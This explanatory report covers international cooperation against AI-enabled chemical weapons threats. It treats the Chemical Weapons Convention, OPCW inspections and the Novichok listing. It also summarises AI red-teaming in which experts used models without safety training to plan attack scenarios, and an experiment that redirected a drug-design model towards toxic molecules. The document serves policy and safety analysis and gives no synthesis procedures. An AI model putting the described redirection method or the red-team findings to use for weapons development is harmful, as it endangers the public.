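# International Cooperation Against AI-Enabled Chemical Threats

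## What is an AI-enabled chemical threat, and who deals with chemical threats today?

Chemical weapons are toxic chemicals used to kill or injure, along with the munitions and equipment built for that purpose. An AI-enabled chemical threat is an attempt to make or use such a weapon in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system supplies some of the knowledge or labour. The system may be a general chatbot, a specialised program that designs molecules or plans how to make them, or the software that runs an automated laboratory. Nearly every state has accepted a ban on chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty in force since 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements it. The treaty's negotiators focused on factories and military stockpiles, and much of the work of stopping smaller plots is done by police forces,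 customs services, chemical suppliers and, more recently, the companies that run AI models.

### The stages of an attack

An attacker has to choose an agent, plan how to produce it, obtain the materials, make it and deliver it to the victims. People who test AI models for dangerous knowledge divide an attack into similar steps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes safety tests on a language model, sorts its test cases by the step at which the imagined attacker is stuck. Its categories include obtaining precursors (the chemicals used to make another chemical), planning the synthesis, scaling up, weaponisation and delivery. Real attacks can skip steps, since someone who steals an industrial chemical that is already toxic doesn't need to synthesise one.

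AI can help most with choosing and planning, because these stages consist mostly of finding and combining information. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk analysis of advanced models, likewise finds that AI's chemical knowledge helps mainly with ideas and design. Specialised software goes further than a chatbot. A synthesis-planning tool proposes steps for making a given molecule, often by working backwards from it (retrosynthesis). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a temporary group under the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, concludes that such tools can lower the technical barriers to planning and shorten the search for a workable route. In *Transdisciplinary developments in science and technology*, two OPCW scientists, Hotchkiss and Clapham, name three AI risks to the treaty: new toxic compounds, new routes to toxic compounds, and automated design and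 production. The first two risks fall entirely within choosing and planning.

An AI model can advise someone on obtaining materials, but a supplier still has to sell them and somebody has to ship them, perhaps across a border.

Making the agent has depended on tacit knowledge, such as how to recognise and fix problems, which chemists gain from practice and seldom write down. The OPCW group says that the need for this knowledge, precursors and specialised equipment has historically limited illicit production. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that expert assessment, general-purpose models can write laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments. The summary also reports substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the real-world risk, given the practical barriers that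 remain. The disputed effect is usually called uplift, meaning the extra ability that an AI system gives a person beyond what they could do with other available means.

Remote laboratories complicate the division between information and physical work. Customers design experiments and order them over the internet, and automated machines at the provider's site handle the chemicals. The OPCW group cites a count by the research organisation RAND that found 15 organisations running such laboratories. The company doing the physical work can check who the customer is and refuse the order, and preventing misuse depends heavily on whether it does. The group warns that when customers use these laboratories, authorities who watch only purchases of chemicals and equipment may get a partial picture.

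Delivery also remains a physical task, and it has hindered attackers who got that far. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995, but its crude dispersal method limited casualties, as the European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* points out.

According to Zarka's *Revolution or Evolution* (2026), weapons of mass destruction have traditionally relied on physical materials and equipment, specialised facilities, and human expertise. AI substitutes most directly for the expertise, and a remote laboratory might provide the facility. An attacker would still need to obtain the materials, so older controls on chemicals remain valuable even if models improve a great deal.

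### Three kinds of actor

The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* names three sources from which chemical weapons might re-emerge: state-sponsored programmes, terrorist or other criminal groups, and lone individuals. The quantities differ enormously. *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a historical brief from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), puts Iraq's arsenal in the 1980s in the low thousands of tonnes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes in 2013, most of it precursors. Aum Shinrikyo wanted up to 80 tonnes of sarin but made only kilograms. The attacks on Kim Jong-nam in Malaysia in 2017 and Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 used a few grams.

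**A state programme** can hire trained chemists and build or convert a plant, so a chatbot probably adds little to what it can already do. Because such a programme is large, inspectors, export-licensing officers and foreign intelligence services can notice its plants, bulk purchases and staff. The country's own police are of little use because they answer to the government that runs the programme, so inspections have to be international, under a treaty that obliges governments to let foreign inspectors in. This works less well against a state that wants only enough poison for one murder, where the task is mostly to establish afterwards who did it.

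**An organised group** has to buy supplies, recruit, rent premises and move materials, usually without a government's protection. Aum Shinrikyo killed eight people in the town of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 in Tokyo the following year, and no terrorist chemical attack since has matched that scale. EUISS suggests this is because the work is complex, the police may find out, and chemical weapons offer a group little that it could not get by other means. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, likewise finds that terrorist groups tend to prefer cheap, reliable methods. AI reduces the complexity but does much less to weaken the other deterrents. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point treats Aum Shinrikyo's record as a reason to doubt what al-Qaeda could have achieved.

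Groups have also used chemicals they did not make. In 2006 and 2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq seized lorries carrying chlorine to water-treatment works and blew them up. The attacks stopped when the government halted the shipments. The useful tools against groups are therefore security for dangerous chemicals, checks by suppliers, customs controls, police cooperation and criminal law. All of these require a government that controls its territory. When the Islamic State group used chemical weapons against Kurdish forces in northern Syria, the Syrian government had joined the CWC but did not control the area, so it could not act against the perpetrators as the treaty requires.

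**A lone individual** has no colleagues to ask and no accomplices who might inform the police. AI may therefore matter more to a lone individual than to any other kind of attacker, and a chatbot conversation may be one of the few traces the person leaves before an attack. Breaking Defense (2026) cites the Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing of January 2025, which law enforcement described as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. The case is evidence that attackers consult chatbots, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The AI company, a shop or chemical supplier, and the local police are best placed to notice such a person.

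A commentary in TIME argues that AI companies have focused on lone attackers with a virus and neglected groups and states, and that chemical weapons involve different technical steps from a transmissible disease. This is a strong objection, since a company that monitors its users' accounts will learn nothing about a government that runs a model on its own computers.

### What the Convention bans

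The CWC bans its 193 member states from developing, producing, acquiring, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons, and it required those with stockpiles to destroy them. Heydenrych reports in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* that they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, under OPCW verification, by 31 August 2024. She adds that some stocks may well have gone undeclared.

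Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published on the OPCW's website, every toxic chemical and every precursor is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose that the treaty permits and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The negotiators chose this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, because a list of banned substances would have gone out of date and would have caught chemicals that industry needs. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. "Toxic" covers any chemical, whatever its origin, whose chemical action on living things can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The rule therefore covers toxic molecules that nobody has yet made, including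 those that a computer proposes.

Manufacturers use phosgene, for example, to make plastics and pesticides, and CDC's *Phosgene*, a fact sheet from the US public health agency, calls it a major industrial chemical. It also damages the lungs, sometimes with a delay of up to 48 hours, and armies used it in the First World War. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* lists it among the choking agents. Phosgene is a chemical weapon when someone keeps even a small amount to release among other people, but not when a plastics firm makes it by the tonne for its own process. Inspectors cannot see intention, but under the second condition they can measure the stock, and phosgene that no plastics business could explain counts against its owner.

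### Schedules, declarations and inspections

The treaty's three Schedules are lists of chemicals used to determine what governments must report and where inspectors go. Newcomers often mistake them for the ban itself, but the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that they do not define chemical weapons. The criteria for each list weigh a chemical's danger against its commercial use. Phosgene, for example, is the first entry on Schedule 3, which is for dangerous chemicals that industry may make in large amounts.

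Chlorine is not on any Schedule. The world made more than 59 million tonnes of it in 2012, too much and in too many places for reporting to be practical. The OPCW still investigated and confirmed chlorine attacks in Syria, because the general purpose criterion covers them. EUISS observed in 2019 that some states, notably Russia, had come to interpret the ban as covering only chemicals on the Schedules.

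A declaration is a state's report to the OPCW on its relevant chemicals, plants and transfers. In Britain, a site that expects to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical such as phosgene in the coming year must declare it in advance, according to guidance from the UK CWC National Authority (2025). The threshold for inspection is higher. The figures below come from the Authority's guide for British companies, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016).

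| Category | Chemicals | Sites open to inspection | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Past weapons and the like, with little or no lawful use | Any declared production facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Dangerous, with limited commercial use | Above 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Dangerous, with large commercial use | Above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
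| Other production facilities | Organic chemicals on no Schedule | Above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Each member state has a National Authority, the office that carries out the treaty at home and acts as the link between the OPCW and the country's factories. The OPCW explains that it may be one or two people in a ministry or, in a country with a large chemical industry, a separate agency. Britain's is in the energy department. When the OPCW announces an inspection, the National Authority telephones the company, meets the inspectors at the airport and stays with them on site. The inspection team, usually two to four people, checks that the declaration is accurate, that nobody is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and that nobody is diverting chemicals to weapons.

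The OPCW describes these routine visits as cooperative, not investigative. They suit declared plants but will not find a hidden laboratory. The treaty provides for challenge inspections for that purpose. Any member state may ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state, declared or not, and the other state may not refuse. The UK CWC National Authority guide gives a notice period of 12 hours and reports that no state had yet requested a challenge inspection.

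Member states have two further duties that affect groups and individuals. They may trade Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals only with each other, and may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-member states only if they receive an end-use certificate and a promise that the chemicals will not be passed on. They must also make it a crime for any person or company to do what the treaty forbids states to do. Each state then handles its own prosecutions. Heydenrych stresses that the OPCW is not an enforcement agency, and that preventing attacks by non-state actors falls largely to the police.

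### The bodies involved

The OPCW also has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, as its working group acknowledges. AI companies hold most of the evidence about the early stages of a plot. Six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum says each of the six has a written framework for severe AI risks. Some governments have set up institutes to study such risks, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

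Suppliers, customs officers and police come across evidence of the later stages, and several international bodies connect them. INTERPOL links national police forces, and the World Customs Organization links customs services. The 1540 Committee monitors how states carry out Resolution 1540, a 2004 UN Security Council resolution that requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. The Australia Group, an informal group of states, coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials and technology.

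| Body | What it can see | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Declarations, declared sites and reported transfers; other sites if a member state requests a challenge inspection | Inspect, investigate alleged use, assist states; it cannot arrest anyone |
| INTERPOL | What national police forces choose to send it | Circulate warnings and notices, support investigations; arrests are for national police |
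| World Customs Organization | Seizures and trends that customs services report | Set common standards, coordinate operations, train officers; seizures are for national customs |
| 1540 Committee | States' reports on their own laws and controls | Review the reports, match requests for help with offers; it does not prosecute |
| Australia Group | Members' information on risky exports and refused licences | Agree common control lists; each government decides on its own licences |
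| AI companies | Queries and accounts on services they host, but not models that others run privately | Refuse requests, close accounts, alert other companies or the police |
| Government AI institutes | Models they test and research they carry out or receive | Assess risks and advise; legal powers differ from country to country |

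## How much does AI help someone who wants to make a chemical weapon?

Some experts who have tried to misuse current AI models rate the models' advice on chemical weapons about as highly as a specialist's. It is much less clear whether this advice would enable an attacker to make a working weapon. Most published tests end with a written plan or a set of answers, and most concern biology, so there is better evidence about how much AI helps with the early stages of an attack than with the later ones.

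### Designing toxic molecules

The best-known demonstration dates from early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described repurposing a generative model that normally helps to design medicines. The model proposes molecules, other software predicts how each one would behave in the body, and the resulting scores steer the next round of proposals. Urbina's group rewarded predicted toxicity, which drug designers normally penalise, and in under six hours of computation the system generated tens of thousands of candidates with high predicted toxicity. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational drug design, these included known chemical warfare agents and new structures with even higher predicted toxicity.

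The search generated known agents, which is some evidence that it was heading towards real poisons. But nobody synthesised or tested any of the candidates, so "tens of thousands" is a count of predictions. Prediction software also tends to be least reliable for molecules unlike those it learned from, and the new structures are the most likely to be in that group. A toxicity score doesn't measure whether a chemist could make the substance, whether it would stay stable in storage, or whether it could reach a victim. The review seems right to draw the narrower lesson that the hazard lies in how easily someone can redirect a drug-design tool, whether or not any particular candidate would have been as toxic as predicted.

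How much an attacker gains from AI that proposes new toxic molecules depends on who the attacker is. Historians and chemists have written about the established agents for decades, so a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which picked one of them, already has candidates. A new molecule would need its own production method and testing, which a state programme with trained chemists and laboratories is far better placed to supply than a lone individual.

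### Asking experts to misuse a chatbot

For groups and individuals, general-purpose models probably matter more than design software, because they explain things and answer follow-up questions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes some of the most detailed tests of how much such models help, and it sorts its models by two thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

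In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a safety report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Mythos 5.1. It contains a rare result specific to chemistry. Anthropic asked specialists in chemical and biological defence to act as attackers, an exercise known as red teaming. They generally used an earlier version of the model without its safety training. The model could search the web and use research tools. Each expert developed a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, then rated that help, known as uplift, from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means insights that few experts in the world could offer.

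Three experts rated the model on chemistry. Two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and no better than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5. The third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. The biology experts' median score was 2. No expert in either field has yet given a model the top score.

It is hard to conclude much from three ratings that cover most of the range. The disagreement could come from the scenarios, from how well each person questioned the model, or from how much each already knew, since an experienced chemist has less to learn from a chatbot. Anthropic says that getting the most out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers, so the 0 is weak evidence that the model knows little. The two high ratings may overstate how much the model would help someone with less expertise, because they are the opinions of experts who knew what to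 ask. Nobody in the exercise attempted the same task without the model, so the comparison with textbooks and web searches also rests on the raters' judgement.

The errors reviewers found are more informative than the scores. Reviewers thought the model very strong at high-level work, such as choosing a scenario and planning logistics, and a very reliable partner for reviewing scientific literature. It did worse on quantities and practical detail. Reviewers documented scaling errors of an order of magnitude, and figures for yield and dose that turned out to be guesses. The model's first plans were optimistic, and it played down real obstacles until users challenged it. Some of its plans ignored stated limits on laboratory space and staff.

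Users tended to carry the model's mistakes forward unless they knew how to challenge it. This matters for estimates of uplift because the people with the most to gain from a chatbot are also the least able to notice when it is wrong. A second exercise supports this. Anthropic had some of its science fellows attempt to design a new or enhanced agent, with instructions similar to those the experts received. The experts had rated most of their own scenarios as feasible, but the fellows' plans were judged only marginally feasible, with significant gaps in the laboratory procedures. The fellows also reported that they had to rely on their own training to get any useful answers.

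### What the companies conclude

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it says it cannot be fully confident either way, and judges that the model has not reached CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, classifies that model the same way and attributes the CB-2 decision to several of the same weaknesses.

The second judgement has become harder to make. In *Claude Fable 5*, the June 2026 system card that also covers Mythos 5, Anthropic called its CB-2 decision much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Two of the three chemistry experts later rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to Mythos 5, so there is little reason to think this concern has gone away. The concern also complicates the common assumption that AI endangers the public mainly by helping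 amateurs, because a team with its own chemists can correct a model's errors and still save time.

These ratings describe a model without its safeguards. Ordinary customers use a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate software monitors conversations and blocks dangerous answers. An attacker would have to get around those defences or find a comparable model that lacks them. The ratings are therefore closer to a worst case than to what a typical user would get. However, Anthropic suspects that the version without safety training is somewhat worse at scientific judgement than the finished model. If so, the red teaming may have understated the finished model's knowledge, and Anthropic says this modestly lowers its confidence in the result.

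Other developers have reached similar positions. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, a major 2026 safety report found that several leading companies had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. Being unable to rule out that risk is a sensible, cautious reason to add safeguards, but it isn't a measurement of uplift or proof that novices can now make these weapons.

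The most recent results come from Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to produce a research report with the model's help. One scenario concerned viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. Yet no report to date had scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model seems to have helped teams write plans much faster, but the graders doubted that the plans would work.

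Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews AI system cards, agrees that this model stays below CB-2. But he complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold, and he doubts that the method would reveal a dangerous jump in advance. That is a fair criticism of any threshold that depends on an overall impression of many results. A more basic limit for the present question is that neither scenario involved a chemical weapon.

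### Biology has been tested far more than chemistry

The table compares the chemistry result with some of the biological tests. All the figures come from two Anthropic documents, the September system card for Mythos 5.1 and a February 2026 risk report.

| Test and model | Field | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming, Mythos 5.1 | Chemistry | Raters' judgement, on a scale from web search (0) to world-leading expert (4) | Two experts: like a knowledgeable specialist; one expert: 0 |
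| Expert red teaming, Mythos 5.1 | Biology | The same scale | Median of 2 |
| Two-day planning trial, Opus 4 | Biology | People with internet access only, who scored 25% | 63% |
| Virology questions with images, Mythos 5.1 | Biology | Experts' average of 22.1% | 58% |
| Two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 | Biology | Anthropic's own benchmark of 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Design and prediction of genetic sequences, Mythos 5.1 | Biology | 57 skilled human participants | Matched the top performers |

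The planning trial is the only one of these that measured uplift directly. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and the other also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People with Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the 25% average of those without it. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, multiplied scores by 1.7.

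Anthropic had set 2.8 as the level of concern. The 63% score had a reported margin of plus or minus 13 points, so if the control group's 25% is taken as exact, the multiple could be anywhere from 2 to 3, which is above or below that level. Every participant's plan also contained at least one critical failure. A plan can earn 63% of the marks and still not work, because a single wrong step may be enough to ruin it. The trial is therefore good evidence that the model improved people's plans, but it gives little evidence of how many of them could have carried one out.

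Neither document reports an equivalent trial for chemistry. The February report presents its table of results as evidence about chemical and biological weapons, but every test in the table is biological. The September system card describes five automated tests, all of which concern viruses or genetic sequences. Its reasons for keeping Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 also ultimately refer to research on new biological weapons.

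Anthropic says it puts pandemics first because a biological attack could do enough damage to matter even if attempts are rare, and because AI could help attackers overcome the lack of knowledge and skill that holds them back. It thinks chemical weapons are less likely to cause comparable harm, because attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to reach catastrophic levels, which would give the authorities chances to detect them before then.

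This is a reasonable way to rank catastrophes, but it fits less well with the purpose of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids a single poisoning as firmly as a massacre. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo underground would fall far below most definitions of a global catastrophe. A company can therefore correctly report that catastrophic chemical risk is low without telling a government much about whether an attack like the one in Tokyo has become more likely. The argument about detection has a similar gap, because the police may not learn of the threat until the first of the "smaller attacks" has happened.

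Some of the biological results probably carry over to chemistry, because searching the literature, putting steps in order and spotting an inconsistency are similar skills in both fields. But unlike a pathogen, a chemical agent doesn't multiply by itself, so an attacker has to produce the whole quantity they intend to use. Materials and scale-up therefore matter more, and a good written plan may help a chemical attacker less than a biological one. On the other hand, industrial chemistry is well documented and may be more forgiving for a beginner than growing living organisms. It isn't obvious which of these considerations is stronger.

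*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment published on the forum LessWrong, supports Anthropic's conclusion on CB-2 but objects to how much of it depends on a few people's opinions. The review notes that only three experts judged the model on chemical weapons. The reviewers also found no sign that Anthropic had let an outside organisation check its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for other dangers, such as its ability to act autonomously. They recommend more experts, new automated tests and an independent assessor with access to the unpublished data.

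Outsiders can judge these tests only by what companies disclose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025, chosen from among the most detailed available, with a reporting framework called STREAM to see which parts of their methods developers describe and which they leave out. The common term "ChemBio" can mislead, because a combined chemical and biological rating may rest almost entirely on virology. A government that wants to know about chemical risk should ask for the chemistry results separately.

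Reports of real misuse have the same imbalance. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven areas of harm include biological misuse and conventional weapons development, but chemical weapons have no category of their own. This is only weak evidence that nobody tried, because Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases for publication.

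### The argument about hands-on skill

Many specialists believe that a chatbot can't remove the main obstacles, above all the lack of tacit knowledge. When a step fails, a beginner often can't tell which of many things went wrong. Someone making a poison in secret also has to learn by trial and error with a product that can kill them.

Scale-up is a separate problem. A process that works in a small flask can behave differently in a large vessel, which is why chemical companies employ engineers for the transition. The errors in Anthropic's tests matter at this stage because a model that sounds confident but is wrong about quantities by a factor of ten may do its user more harm than good.

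*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), argues instead that specialists exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. It warns that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create false confidence. The paper is about biological weapons, but one of its main examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

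The example is strong evidence that a lone attacker can sometimes manage difficult laboratory work, but it is less helpful for estimating what AI adds. The attack took place in 2011, so the attacker had no chatbot, and someone so patient may have needed one less than most people would. An explosive also differs from a toxic agent in the dangers it poses to its maker and in how it reaches its victims. Still, the case suggests that determination and written sources can sometimes replace formal training. If so, a model that makes those sources easier to follow could help more people succeed.

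The two sides disagree most directly about troubleshooting. When something goes wrong, a user can describe the problem to a chatbot and ask what to try next, which isn't possible with a textbook. If such exchanges convey most of what a chemist learns from a supervisor, the skill barrier will fall as models improve. It will fall much more slowly if the important cues are hard to put into words or a beginner doesn't notice them. Anthropic reports that experts disagree about this, which is one reason it is uncertain about the real-world risk. Its other two reasons are that nobody knows how skilled future attackers will be and that testers have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

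To narrow the disagreement, researchers could ask beginners to carry out safe laboratory work of comparable difficulty, give half of them an AI model, and compare how many in each group succeed. Unlike ratings of written plans, this experiment would measure what people can do in a laboratory, though its relevance would depend on how closely the safe task resembled the dangerous one.

Automation might get round the skill barrier, since the customer of a remote laboratory needs much less manual skill. AI is less able to help with getting materials. The experts rated Mythos 5.1's logistical planning highly, which suggests that a model could help someone organise purchases, but it cannot make a supplier ship them. This is one reason the OPCW is interested in signs of misuse in orders for chemicals and equipment as well as in computer queries.

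### Where earlier groups failed

Aum Shinrikyo already had much of what a chatbot might provide. Its members included university-trained chemists who chose a nerve agent and worked out how to produce it. The cult also had money and its own premises. Yet its large production plant leaked and never reached the intended scale. Before the Tokyo attack, the cult expected a police raid, so its chemists made the agent in a hurry. The product was impure and badly dispersed.

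Its failures therefore came mostly in production and delivery, after the stages where AI has shown the clearest benefit. This supports the sceptics. A good troubleshooting assistant might have solved some of the plant's problems, though one with the faults Anthropic's reviewers found could have added to them. Better information would not have removed the smell and leaks that drew the neighbours' attention, or the pressure from the police.

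The same history also supports a more worrying reading, because a private group with no state behind it did make a nerve agent and killed people with it twice. If a model can now replace part of the expertise that Aum had to recruit, smaller and less qualified groups might get as far as the cult did. AI would then increase the number of groups capable of an attack like the one in Tokyo more than it would increase the severity of the worst attack a capable group could carry out. Anthropic's tests do not show whether this is true, because the people who rated the model most highly already had the expertise it might replace.

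Unlike Aum, the Islamic State group governed territory, so its specialists could work without fear of local police. For several years it held parts of Iraq and Syria, including Mosul and its university laboratories. It produced a crude blister agent of a type used in the First World War and fired it in artillery shells and rockets. The attacks injured people and spread fear, but they killed far fewer people than the group's guns and bombs did.

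Technical difficulty alone does not explain this. The group was also fighting a war on several fronts, the American-led coalition attacked its chemical facilities and personnel, and its conventional weapons were effective enough. Still, its case shows that time, space and freedom from the police were not enough to produce an effective chemical arsenal. Advice from an AI model would have helped with only some of what the group lacked, and would not have protected it from the air strikes.

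Two groups are a small sample, and both began their programmes before capable chatbots existed. Later groups may also choose to use existing chemicals instead of making their own, as al-Qaeda in Iraq did when it blew up lorries carrying chlorine. Those attacks skipped the stages that AI developers test most, so improving or restricting a model's knowledge of synthesis would have made little difference to them.

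## Which international rules already cover AI-designed chemicals, AI tools and remote laboratories?

Governments wrote the main international rules on chemical weapons before anyone was using AI to design molecules, but the rules still forbid turning an AI-designed chemical into a weapon because they depend on its intended use. They are much weaker at giving warning that someone is developing a weapon, because declarations, inspections and export licences mostly apply to chemicals and equipment on government lists. People can use AI to design molecules that are not on any list and to get advice that does not pass through customs.

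The table compares three sets of rules: the CWC, Resolution 1540 and the Australia Group's export controls.

| Rules | New toxic molecule | AI model or synthesis-planning tool | Remote laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWC | A chemical weapon if someone intends it as one; no routine declaration of the molecule unless it is on a Schedule | Not a weapon in itself; states must outlaw using it to help someone make one | The same ban as anywhere else; output usually too small for routine inspection |
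| Resolution 1540 | States must outlaw chemical weapons in private hands, whatever the molecule | States must outlaw assistance; controls on the tool itself depend on treaties and control lists | States must outlaw assistance; no explicit duty to license or inspect laboratories |
| Australia Group | Usually unlisted; needs a licence if the exporter knows or learns of a weapons purpose | A few specialised programs on the lists; exemption for published software and information | Licences for shipping listed chemicals; rules for online services differ by country |

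### New molecules under the Convention

Suppose a group uses a generative model to find a toxic molecule that nobody has made before, then makes some of it to attack a railway station. Under the general purpose criterion in Article II of the CWC, any amount of that substance is a chemical weapon, even if no official identified the molecule in advance.

Article I contains the ban but binds only states. The treaty applies to the group through the criminal laws that states must pass under Article VII (text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *National Implementation Measures* page). Article VI, on industry, adds a wider duty. According to VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from a London organisation that helps states draft such laws, governments must ensure that people under their jurisdiction develop, make, transfer and use toxic chemicals and precursors only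 for peaceful purposes. This applies whether or not the chemical is on a Schedule.

The effectiveness of these duties depends on the laws that states pass, and dozens of member states still lack complete ones. Courts can also read the laws narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's door handle, car and letterbox. The wording of the American law that implements the CWC covered what she did, but the Court held that Congress had not meant it to reach an ordinary local assault. Prosecutors would have a much easier case against someone who attacked a railway station.

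It is less clear when the offence begins. A computer file that describes a molecule is not a chemical, so it cannot be a chemical weapon. But Article I also bans *developing* chemical weapons, and the treaty does not define that word. On a natural reading, someone who designs a molecule and plans to make and use it has started to develop a weapon. Urbina's group had no such plan and generated its candidates as a warning. The same list of molecules could therefore be harmless research or evidence of a crime, depending on what its owner planned, and a prosecutor would have to prove that plan from messages, purchases or other conduct.

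Detection is a bigger problem than legality. Nobody has to report a new molecule to the OPCW by name if it is not on a Schedule. Under the rules for plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, which India's National Authority (NACWC) summarises in *Fundamental Provisions*, declarations describe the plant and its approximate output, not every compound. Making a few kilograms for a plot would also be far below the threshold for inspection. A member state could request a challenge inspection, but it would first need a reason to suspect a particular place.

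### How long it took to list the Novichok agents

Member states could respond by adding more molecules to the Schedules, but they have made only one set of additions, and that process was slow.

Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed from the 1970s onwards. One of those chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in the early 1990s, but none of the agents was yet listed in the Schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention when attackers used one against Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018. Chemistry World pointed out that the attack still breached the treaty.

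On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia separately proposed adding five. CBW Events, which reports on OPCW meetings, noted that both proposals included the Salisbury agent. Many delegations were content with Russia's first four families but questioned whether the fifth met the criteria for Schedule 1. McLeish, in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, records that Russia eventually dropped the fifth family, which made a deal possible.

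| Date | Step | Days since the joint proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submit their proposal | 0 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council, the OPCW's 41-member governing body, adopts it | 90 |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council votes on Russia's proposal and does not adopt it | 132 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the January decision and Burundi to the February one, so both proposals go to the full membership | 175 |
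| 24 September 2019 | Russia drops its disputed fifth family | 343 |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference of the States Parties adopts both proposals by consensus | 407 |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect | 600 |

This was the treaty's fast procedure. Changes to the Schedules don't need ratification by national parliaments and take effect 180 days after the Director-General formally notifies member states, according to OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). Before that, Article XV gives the Council 90 days to make a recommendation and member states another 90 days to object. An unopposed proposal could therefore take about a year if each stage used its full time. Here, the objections added roughly eight months.

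Conditions were also unusually favourable. An attack had drawn the world's attention to these chemicals, governments had laboratory evidence about at least one of them, and Russia and the Western states eventually both wanted to list them. A molecule that exists only as a computer prediction would have none of these advantages.

The Schedules are still of some use against software like Urbina's, which produced its candidates within hours, because a single entry can cover a whole family of related molecules. Hotchkiss and Clapham count four new entries from the Novichok amendment, which together cover a very large number of compounds. The criteria for Schedule 1 also allow states to list a close relative of a listed agent based on its expected properties, without making and testing every member of the family.

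Broad families also have drawbacks. Many pesticides and medicines are chemically related to nerve agents, so widening a family requires more lawful businesses to file reports and accept inspections. Yet the OPCW working group on AI estimates that thousands of possible relatives of known agents fall outside current controls and may be similarly lethal. Because the Schedules are public, adding a long list of predicted poisons would identify candidate chemicals for attackers.

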